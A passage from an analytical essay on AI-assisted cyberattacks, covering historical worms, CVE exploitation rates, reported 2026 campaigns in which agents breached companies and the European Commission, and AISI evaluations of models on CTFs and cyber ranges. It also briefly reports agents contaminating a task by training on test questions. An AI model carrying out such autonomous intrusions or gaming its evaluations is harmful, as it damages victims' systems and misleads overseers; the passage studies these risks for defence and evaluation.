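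Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* shows how much the narrowing can matter. Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools, tried several models on a flaw that Mythos had found. None found it when given the whole file. When given only the relevant function, a short section of the program, they came closer, but none identified the flaw reliably. They succeeded consistently only when the instructions described how the flaw worked.

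False alarms are another problem. After a reader raised it, Fort tested the models on the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. Six models had three tries each, and in 12 of the 18 tries they wrongly reported that the flaw was still there. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model that flagged every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would report 6,670 functions, and only 10 of those reports would be right. Newly corrected code may be unusually easy to misjudge, so the rate on ordinary code could be much lower. But recognising a flaw on request is much easier than picking it out of a whole program.

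AISLE answered some of these objections with a second experiment, reported in *System Over Model*. A simple search system scanned whole codebases without being told where to look. It rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, with models as small as the smallest in Fort's first test. It also found new bugs in FreeBSD that the developers confirmed. This is much better evidence for the persistence side, because the small models did the searching themselves.

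AISLE's earlier work also makes it hard to credit a single leading model. Fort reports that the company has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL since mid-2025, some more than 25 years old, using models from several developers. Anthropic's models were among them but weren't consistently the best. OSS-Fuzz tests OpenSSL, so these were flaws that fuzzing had missed. Finding them required models that could read code, which fuzzers don't do, but it didn't require Mythos Preview.

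Both companies have a commercial interest in this dispute, since Anthropic sells access to its models and AISLE sells a system that can use anyone's. Their results are reasonably consistent if some of the flaws that fuzzers missed were easy for almost any competent reader of code to spot, and had survived because there were too few such readers. For those flaws, cheap models and broad coverage may be the better use of money. Finding other flaws takes more insight than most small models have, so a wider search may not help.

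A system can filter out many false alarms by running the program to see whether a suspected flaw causes a crash. Anthropic's agents did this, while the small models in Fort's first test could only read the code and answer. With such a check, an attacker could use a cheap model that is only occasionally right. But the check doesn't help if the model never suggests the flaw. Writing a working exploit may also remain harder for small models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that even the reports most sceptical of Anthropic's account leave open whether Mythos Preview keeps an advantage there.

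## Are known weaknesses enough to cause serious harm?

An attacker has little need for a new flaw if known ones already allow enough damage. People have been writing programs that automatically exploit known weaknesses since at least 1988, so there is a long record of how much harm such programs can do without AI.

### Automated attacks before AI

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. By a rough guess, it reached 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm tried weak passwords and used a debugging feature that many administrators had left switched on in their mail software. It also exploited a programming mistake in a minor service that gave out information about users. This was the cleverer part, because few people then realised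 that such a mistake could give an outsider control of a machine. The worm deleted nothing, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use, which Morris apparently hadn't intended.

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the machines on a network for known weaknesses. Critics expected a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Defenders replied that intruders already had similar tools and that administrators needed them too. The expected wave never came. Yet in late 1996, when Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, he found potentially serious problems at nearly two thirds of them. A free scanner and many weak machines were therefore not enough to cause a disaster. Attackers still had to want to break in and spend time doing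 it, and there was much less to steal online in 1995.

Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman released ZMap, a research tool for scanning the internet, in 2013. They showed that one ordinary computer with a fast connection could use it to check nearly every public address on the internet in under 45 minutes. In one survey, they found about 3.4 million devices with known flaws in the software that helps household gadgets find each other. They pointed out that an attacker could have infected those devices about as quickly as they had counted them. This research doesn't show that anyone was harmed, but it does show that attackers could search nearly the whole public internet for known weaknesses a decade before they had AI agents.

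The Mirai worm caused serious harm in 2016 without using any new flaw. It searched the internet for cameras, home routers and similar devices and tried about 60 usernames and passwords that manufacturers had set as defaults. Its authors, young men who had been fighting over the business of hosting Minecraft games, wrote it competently, but it needed only an unchanged default password to get into a device. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. On 21 October someone used infected devices to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for much of the day.

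In May 2017, WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, and estimated that they cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The flaw was a known weakness by then, and nearly every victim could have installed the patch. But ordinary criminals hadn't worked out how to exploit it. The NSA had secretly developed an exploit, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years, including in January 2016, when Rob Joyce was publicly playing down the importance of zero-days.

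Mirai is therefore the better evidence that persistence can do serious harm without cleverness. WannaCry shows that a known flaw can be just as harmful, but that someone may need a lot of skill to write a working exploit for it. In 2017 criminals had to wait for a leak to get an exploit that good, but future attackers won't have to if agents can write such exploits from published information.

### How few flaws attackers use

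Security organisations record publicly disclosed software flaws in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Attackers use very few of them. In September 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) highlighted an analysis of 253,912 recorded flaws, of which 3,769, or about 1.5%, were confirmed to have been exploited.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has a similar figure for 2026, when the list grew very quickly. By 13 November it had counted 100,222 new entries, and the share that attackers exploited was steady at about 1.4%, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

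Other counts give quite different shares.

| Source | Period covered | Recorded flaws | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) | To end of 2022 | 192,035 | 12,243 | 6.4% |
| American government list, in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) | To end of 2025 | Over 200,000 | 1,484 | Under 0.75% |
| Analysis highlighted by Whitehouse | To September 2026 | 253,912 | 3,769 | 1.5% |
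| *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) | To 3 November 2026 | 418,263 | 3,690 | 0.9% |

The figures probably differ largely because the sources accept different evidence. The highest combines reports of exploitation activity from several sources. The lowest comes from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of attacks and can tell owners what to do about it. The total number of recorded flaws also depends on who may add entries. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue entries, which raises that total but not the number of exploited flaws. The site therefore never calculates the share of recorded flaws that are exploited.

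Most exploited flaws do limited damage. *Vulnerability Abundance* cites a finding by the security company Kenna that only 6% of exploited flaws affected more than one organisation in 100. If that held for the 3,769 flaws in the September analysis, about 226 of them would have affected that many organisations.

The CVE list also leaves out much of what counts as a known weakness. It records flaws in products, so it usually doesn't include a company's leaked password or a database someone left open. An attacker could break into thousands of organisations through such mistakes without changing any of these figures.

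### Do attackers need few flaws, or lack the time to use more?

Attackers may exploit few flaws because they need only a few. A criminal who can enter thousands of organisations through one popular firewall has little reason to learn how to attack an obscure accounting program. If so, agents would attack faster and more often, but mostly through the same few flaws.

The limit may instead have been labour, because skilled attackers are scarce. They may have written attacks only for the flaws they expected to gain the most from. If so, agents could write attacks for tens of thousands of neglected flaws, and organisations could no longer safely delay fixing them.

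The list's sudden growth provides a rough test of whether attackers need only a fixed number of flaws. Cornelißen gives another tracker's total of 48,150 new flaws for all of 2025, less than half of this year's number. If attackers do need only a fixed number, the exploited share should have fallen by about half. If the share stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400.

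Google's figures also show an increase, though its count is much narrower. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). That is about two thirds more per month. Disclosures of new flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

This counts against the idea that attackers need only a fixed number of flaws, but it doesn't prove that labour was the limit. When people search more software, they find more flaws in popular products, which attackers would have wanted anyway. If labour had been the main limit and agents had removed that limit, the share of flaws exploited should have risen well above 1.4%. But attackers may not have caught up yet, since many of this year's flaws are only weeks old.

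The flaws that AI finds don't seem especially useful to attackers so far. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only 1% of them as of July 2026, and that a VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. Some may be in programs that few people use, or may be hard to turn into an attack, like the one Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg.

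Google's explanation for the increase supports the labour argument. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Greig reports that the group attributes the increase to the quick conversion of dangerous flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Kelli Vanderlee, one of its analysts, suggested that attackers might find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to look for unknown flaws. If she is right, agents are saving attackers skilled work on flaws that defenders already know about.

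### Zero-days that caused widespread harm

Attackers use zero-days in broad campaigns as well as for spying on one carefully chosen target. In 2025 attackers exploited four zero-days in Microsoft SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. CyberScoop reports that they initially compromised more than 400 organisations, including the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Two of the four were variants of the other two, which Microsoft had already disclosed.

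VulnCheck's data on ransomware are harder to reconcile with the persistence argument. According to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%*, 56.4% of the flaws VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered through zero-day attacks. Ransomware gangs do use zero-days, even though the NCSC's recent cases involved no new weaknesses.

However, that percentage counts flaws, not victims. Suppose a gang uses an unknown flaw against 10 organisations, the software's maker issues a patch, and other criminals then use the same flaw against 1,000 organisations that haven't installed the patch. VulnCheck would count the flaw as one first used in a zero-day attack, but 99% of its victims could have patched in time. These numbers are invented, though WannaCry followed roughly this course. To learn how much harm zero-days do, researchers would need to know whether a patch existed when each victim lost control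 of its systems.

Attackers keep trying to exploit flaws long after patches are available. According to Zero Day Clock, decoy machines that researchers use to observe attacks recorded attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018 in the first week of September 2026. These were only attempts, and decoys can't show how many real machines were still vulnerable.

### Low-skilled attackers and 600 firewalls

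In February 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team described a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that had broken into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords on accounts protected only by a password. Amazon saw no sign that they had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

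The attackers used commercial AI models to plan their work and write their tools. Inside some of the networks, they targeted stored passwords and backups, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack. Amazon thought they had limited technical skill and that AI had let them work at a scale that would otherwise have required a much larger team.

The attackers' own notes recorded repeated failures on systems whose owners had installed patches or closed unused services, and the attackers usually moved on to an easier victim. AI had let them attack many more targets, but apparently had not given them the skill to break into difficult ones. A person was still directing much of this work, so the case is weaker evidence of what an agent could do alone.

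### A hundred breaches for $5,000

A campaign that began on 25 September needed much less human effort. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who sent agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and did no further work on the attacks. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. They used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the campaign cost about $5,000 in total.

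These are some of the few real figures that fit the earlier formula for cost per success. Each website cost about $4 to attack and about one in 12 attacks succeeded, so each breach cost about $50. That success rate would be poor for a hired expert but hardly mattered at $4 a try. Deere and Cummins are large companies that can afford security staff, so neglected small firms were not the only victims. However, a "breach" could mean anything from access to one minor website to control of a company's network.

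Agents have also kept up attacks on a single victim. In October the founder of OpenCode, a platform for AI-assisted programming, said that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

### Artex and the European Commission

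Like SATAN, the attack framework Artex is a free testing tool that attackers can use against other people's systems. But SATAN only produced a report for a person to act on, while Artex can also carry out the attack.

Its developers released it in July 2026, and by mid-November the FBI was warning that attackers had used it against government agencies and many critical sectors around the world. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. At that speed, an attack that begins after the staff go home can be over before they return.

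The best-known victim is the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. It was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as Artex. The Commission's spokesperson called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the software.

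The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline to protect them, so its response may have caused some of this disruption. On 19 November the spokesperson said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. By 24 November the Commission had found that the attackers had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its online training site (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

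Ten days without a working payroll system is serious for an institution with tens of thousands of staff, but far from catastrophic. Investigators also haven't published which weakness let the attackers in. Until they do, the case is good evidence that an AI-assisted attack can disrupt a large and prominent organisation, but not that a known weakness was enough to do it.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is another free testing framework that attackers have adopted. Some had earlier used it against FortiGate firewalls, probably in the campaign that Amazon described. The security company TrendAI found it again when it examined three servers that attackers had left exposed to the internet. The servers held the attackers' tools, target lists, logs and results, so TrendAI learned much more than investigators usually can from a victim.

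On one server, CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents. They handled every stage from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports, and could also produce fake login pages in Japanese, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In a short period in October, they checked suspected weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, including at least 16 in Japan. The platform produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence.

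Nobody has published how many of the 19 organisations the agents broke into, and a report on a weakness doesn't show that they got in. This makes it hard to say where the agents failed. The clearest failure was that the operator neglected to secure the server running the 44 hacking agents.

People did more of the work on the other two servers. On one, an attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making during a 24-day campaign. The attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password, then stole land records, email data and Windows passwords. On the other, an experienced operator used AI only to help write tools, and ran at least six campaigns in ten months against network equipment with published flaws or exposed credentials.

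All three attackers targeted similar weaknesses, although they used AI very differently. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Three exposed servers are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, since attackers careful enough to use new techniques may also protect their own machines.

### When did the attacks increase?

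The attacks seem to have increased before officials said so. On 3 November, Richard Horne expected the unprecedented rise "in the coming months", according to the early November edition of Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026). Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which could make the change appear to have happened within three weeks.

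But the agency dated that rise from September, so it was already weeks old when Horne gave his speech. The campaign against 1,200 websites had begun on 25 September, and on 21 October Forlini wrote about a growing wave of attacks. Official reports come later. The European Commission took four weeks to publicly confirm its own incident, and a national agency has to wait for many victims to notice, investigate and report attacks.

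The statements were also about different things. The experts compared exploitation with the number of new flaws, while the NCSC described attacks in which AI played a part. An agent that logs in with a leaked password would add to the NCSC's total without exploiting a recorded flaw, so both statements could have been true at the same time.

The release of Artex in July is consistent with a rise that began in September, since attackers would have needed time to learn to use it. But cheaper and more capable models became available over the same months, so it is hard to know how much the framework mattered. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks once they knew what traces Artex leaves, in which case some of the increase would reflect better detection. Nobody has published the counts needed to separate these explanations.

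### Well-defended systems

Whether known weaknesses alone could cause a catastrophe at a well-defended organisation depends partly on what "well-defended" means. If it means having no known weaknesses, the answer is no by definition. A more useful definition is an organisation that follows recognised standards and has people watching for intruders but, like most large organisations, has overlooked something.

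Colonial Pipeline is probably the closest example of severe harm from a single oversight. In May 2021, criminals used a leaked password to enter the American company's network through an old remote-access account that required no other check. The company shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. However, the criminals had attacked the company's business systems, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The account's reliance on a single password also suggests that the company's defences weren't especially good.

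The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more damage, which a former White House official put at about $10 billion. It spread using the same leaked NSA exploit as WannaCry and passwords it collected along the way, so it could take over even patched machines. But the attackers first got into most victims by secretly altering the updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, so these victims let them in by following the ordinary good practice of installing updates.

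Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no connection to the internet. It used four zero-days. Only a handful of attacks have physically damaged such a heavily protected target, so Stuxnet can't prove that zero-days are necessary. But their use suggests that well-funded, expert attackers didn't expect known weaknesses to be enough.

Mirai shows that a careful organisation can also be harmed by weaknesses in other people's systems. The attack used cameras and routers with weak passwords to flood Dyn with traffic. Fixing every weakness in its own systems would not have protected Dyn. Such an attack can make services unavailable, but it doesn't give the attacker control of them.

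None of the agent campaigns described here caused lasting damage to power, water or payment systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but this is a forecast, and such attacks could fail. The record of large-scale attacks by agents covers only a few months. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted money or data, and those in Amazon's account gave up quickly on hard targets because easier ones were available. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to one well-defended network with the same agents.

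## Do agents succeed by trying longer or by being better?

When attackers give up on a hard target, researchers can't see how far their agents could have got. In contests and cyber ranges, every agent faces the same target and the evaluator decides how long it may keep trying, so researchers can test persistence and ability separately. They can measure the effect of trying longer by raising a model's token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. Substituting a newer model while keeping the budget the same shows how much improvement comes from the model.

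In AISI's tests on capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs) and The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated company network, longer attempts and newer models both brought large gains. Newer models also gained more from longer attempts, so it is hard to treat persistence and skill as rival explanations.

### What an average score hides

The simplest score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all tasks. Evaluators use pass@k to measure how much repeated attempts help. It is the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is the same as the simplest score, and pass@10 gives the model ten attempts at each task.

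Applying the formula for repeated attempts to a model's average success rate can badly overestimate its pass@10. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of a contest and no chance in the other half, its average is 25%, and the formula gives 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. With ten attempts per task, the model would actually solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall.

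| Attempts per task | Tasks the model solves | What the formula predicts from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 44% |
| 5 | 48% | 76% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |

The formula applies the average success rate to every task. Its answer of 94% would be right for a model that had a 25% chance at each one. The two models have the same average score, but an attacker who can make ten attempts at each target would get nearly twice as many successes from the second.

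Evaluators avoid the error by working out pass@k for each task separately and only then averaging. If a model succeeded in c of its n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Say the model succeeded in two of five attempts. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and three of those pairs contain no success, so pass@2 for that task is 70%.

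Some tasks that a model never solves may be broken. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, found faults affecting 6% of the challenges in existing CTF collections, and 17 challenges would not run even after repairs. Testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission have run a joint exercise on problems of this kind. Its main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and the models' scores were secondary (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). AISI led the cybersecurity part, which includes separate analyses of prompt wording and of bugs in the virtual machines. A model that fails because of either problem may seem to have reached the limit of its skill.

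### More tokens for the same model

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) combines AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTFs and for five models on The Last Ones, a cyber range. The models date from April 2025 to April 2026. Each had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens for a CTF and up to 100 million for the range. No model can hold that much text at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaced older parts of a run with the model's own summary.

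For each model, the researchers drew a success curve, which shows how much the model had achieved by each point in its budget. The curve can't fall, but it can level off before the budget runs out. On the CTFs, all ten models' curves were still rising at the end of the budget, though the researchers counted a curve as rising if it gained as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five curves were still rising and two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve had levelled off probably because the model reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

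Larger token budgets raise success rates, but with diminishing returns. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Böhme and Falk had found a similar pattern with fuzzers, where each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and if the pattern holds, another gain of that size would take about 250 million. An attacker might still pay for it, since runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

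A small token budget lowers success most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose nearly in proportion to the time it would take a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

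AISI uses the same human times to calculate a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on the CTFs from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI had earlier estimated that, at a fixed budget, the leading models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, buying twenty times as many tokens would have given an attacker about the same sixfold gain as waiting a year for better models.

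### Newer models on the same budget

The opposite experiment keeps the budget small and changes the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, with the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the collection's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

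A larger budget would probably not have closed that gap for Sonnet 4.5. Twenty times as many tokens multiplied the other model's horizon by six, and the same gain would have raised Sonnet 4.5's from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half. The comparison is rough, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few people have attempted them. But eight hours is thirty times as long as 16 minutes, so even a large error would not account for most of the difference.

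Results on The Last Ones also improved from model to model. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model averaged six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI later received a newer version, which finished the range twice as often. NIST reports that the most capable American models were averaging 28.5 steps by July 2026. Each attempt below had a limit of 100 million tokens.

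| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. However, the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

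In the table, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 also got almost equally far on average, but only Kimi K3 ever took over the whole network. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* calls the range deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. Still, an attacker who needs only one success would care much more about the one complete attack than about the average.

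Companies change many things at once between releases, which weakens comparisons between commercial models. Zhuo and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They further trained small open models on 9,464 simulated records of agents solving CTFs, generated from competitors' published write-ups. They tested each model before and after this training on about 320 challenges, with one attempt per challenge and at most 40 turns per attempt.

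| Model | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 33.4% |

After training, the smallest model did slightly better than a model with four times as many parameters that hadn't had this training. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them costs more to run. Both models had 40 turns, so the improvement must have come from using them better. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that the trained models were better at making progress without getting stuck. The training records included failed attempts, debugging and changes of approach, so the models may have learned how to recover from mistakes as well as how to attack.

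These models are weak by current standards. Even the best of them solved only 13.5% of the university-level challenges after training. Forty turns is also very few compared with the 1,000 that Irregular allowed in its work with AISI. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve a great deal without being given more turns, but not how a small model would do with many more.

### Why newer models gain more from a larger budget

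In AISI's tests, extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones, so the effects of budget and skill don't simply add up. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with how steeply its success on the CTFs rose with more tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 that age made no difference.

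Giving models more tokens makes the field appear to progress faster. AISI estimates that the trend in the leading models' time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways in which a newer model can be better. It may solve tasks that older models couldn't (reach), solve the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). They counted a task as within a model's reach if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. On their estimates for a CTF of average difficulty, going from the oldest model to the newest

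- raised the chance that the task was within reach by about 49 percentage points,
- raised the success rate on tasks within reach by about 22 points, and
- cut the tokens that the model wrote per solved task by about three quarters.

An attacker with an older model could make up for lower reliability by trying more often, and for lower efficiency by paying more. It is much harder to make up for limited reach in these ways. Because reach improved so much, the estimates suggest that newer models can do things that older ones can't, however long the older ones try.

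But part of the gain in reach may really be a gain in reliability. If an older model solves a task one time in ten, it has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so the researchers would almost always have counted the task as out of reach. An attacker who ran the same model 50 times would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Running the old models hundreds of times on the tasks that only newer ones solved would show how much of the new reach an attacker could have achieved by retrying with an old model.

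The curves became steeper only recently. AISI and Irregular report that extra budget previously made little difference to results, because many models soon lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly. They date the change to models released since November 2025, which could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. AISI gave old and new models the same kind of supporting software, including the automatic summaries, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

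AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. An attacker may therefore gain from using several models, as in the search for flaws.

### Long runs that go nowhere

A model can also work for a long time on the wrong approach. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on a different kind of long task, in which they had ten hours to train a small language model to score better on a set of problems. The paper distinguished carrying out a strategy, by fixing bugs and adjusting settings, from changing the strategy, for example by switching to another training method.

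The agents carried out their strategies well but hardly ever changed them. Across 1,338 runs, they changed strategy between consecutive rounds of training only 74 times out of 3,557, or about 2%. They tended to start with their usual method, whatever the task, and kept refining it even when it barely worked.

Lim and colleagues then gave an agent a journal, a library of techniques and a second agent to review its work. The agent used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens with this help, and its results on the easier problems improved considerably. On the hardest set, from a mathematics competition, it used about 14 million more tokens and got one more answer right, which could have been luck. It accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about how to carry out its strategy and none of the 21 about changing it. When a person told the agent to switch strategy partway through, it scored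 up to 17 points higher than when it continued alone with the same time left.

If hacking agents behave like this, one that settles on the wrong way into a network could use 50 million tokens refining an approach that will never work. An attacker could avoid this by starting several independent attempts, in the hope that some begin differently. McFadyen and colleagues tested this idea on other kinds of task, but not on hacking. The closest was TerminalBench, a set of practical problems that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each solved 72.0% of these problems on average, compared with 65.7% for one attempt of 10 million.

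Restarting helped newer models less, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. This is surprising because Opus 4.6 seldom abandoned a failing strategy in Lim and colleagues' experiments with extra help. Perhaps it can change strategy when a command fails at once, but not when it has to wait hours for a disappointing score. Or perhaps 1 million tokens was too few for the harder TerminalBench problems, so the short attempts ended before they could succeed.

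It is also uncertain how far Lim and colleagues' result applies to the newest models. They left several out of their main experiments because, as agents, those models either produced results that varied too much between runs or contaminated the training, for example by training the small model on test questions. In the Zero Energy test, the Astra models formed hypotheses and tried experiments, which suggests that they could abandon a failed idea.

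### Is sustained effort a skill?

Buying more tokens takes only money, but to keep making progress after ten million of them, a model has to keep track of its work and abandon dead ends. Older models were bad at this, so they gained little from a larger token budget. Lim and colleagues' agents could do only part of it, and extra tokens improved their results until the problem required a new strategy. Recent models, which could presumably do more of it, gained the most in AISI's tests.

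The ability to sustain useful effort is distinct from knowledge of computer security, and it has improved along with the models. A model could know every textbook technique and still lose track of which machines it had already searched, while a better-organised model with less knowledge might get further.

The two abilities are hard to measure separately. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI points out that the model may have lacked the security skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain such a long task, and we can't tell which from how far it got.

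One way to find out would be to start a fresh run at the step where the model stalled, with a short note of everything it needed from the earlier steps. If it then passed the step easily, it must have had the skill, and the length of the original run probably caused the failure. If it failed repeatedly, it more likely lacked the skill.

Sustained effort can count as either persistence or skill, but an attacker can't get fifteen useful hours from a model that stops making progress after one, whatever the budget. Persistence better describes repeated attempts at a task that a model can already sometimes do. In long attacks where every step depends on the last, the tests suggest that skill matters more, and a skilled model uses extra tokens to keep making progress.

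### Would a real target confirm success?

In AISI's cyber tests, the evaluators told the models whether they had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. A real victim would not tell an attacker this, so the results may overstate what a larger budget would achieve in practice.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of feedback on tasks other than hacking. They let models submit an answer, revise it and resubmit. After each try, some models learned whether the answer was right, while others learned only that the evaluators had saved it. The results depended heavily on the type of task.

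| Task | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16.0 points | 12.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line problems) | 12.4 points | 8.4 points |

Being told that an answer is wrong is very useful on the exam questions because a model has no way to check its answer. This feedback made only a small difference on TerminalBench, where a model can run its solution and see what happens, and that difference could be due to chance. AISI similarly suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work.

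Breaking into a system is more like TerminalBench than an exam, because an agent that tries a stolen password can see for itself whether it works. Other parts of an attack provide much less feedback. An agent may not know whether the files it has found are the valuable ones, or whether a machine that looks important is a decoy. Feedback also reduced the number of tries models needed on TerminalBench. They made most of their gains within 5 submissions with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it. In a real network, those extra tries could expose the attacker.

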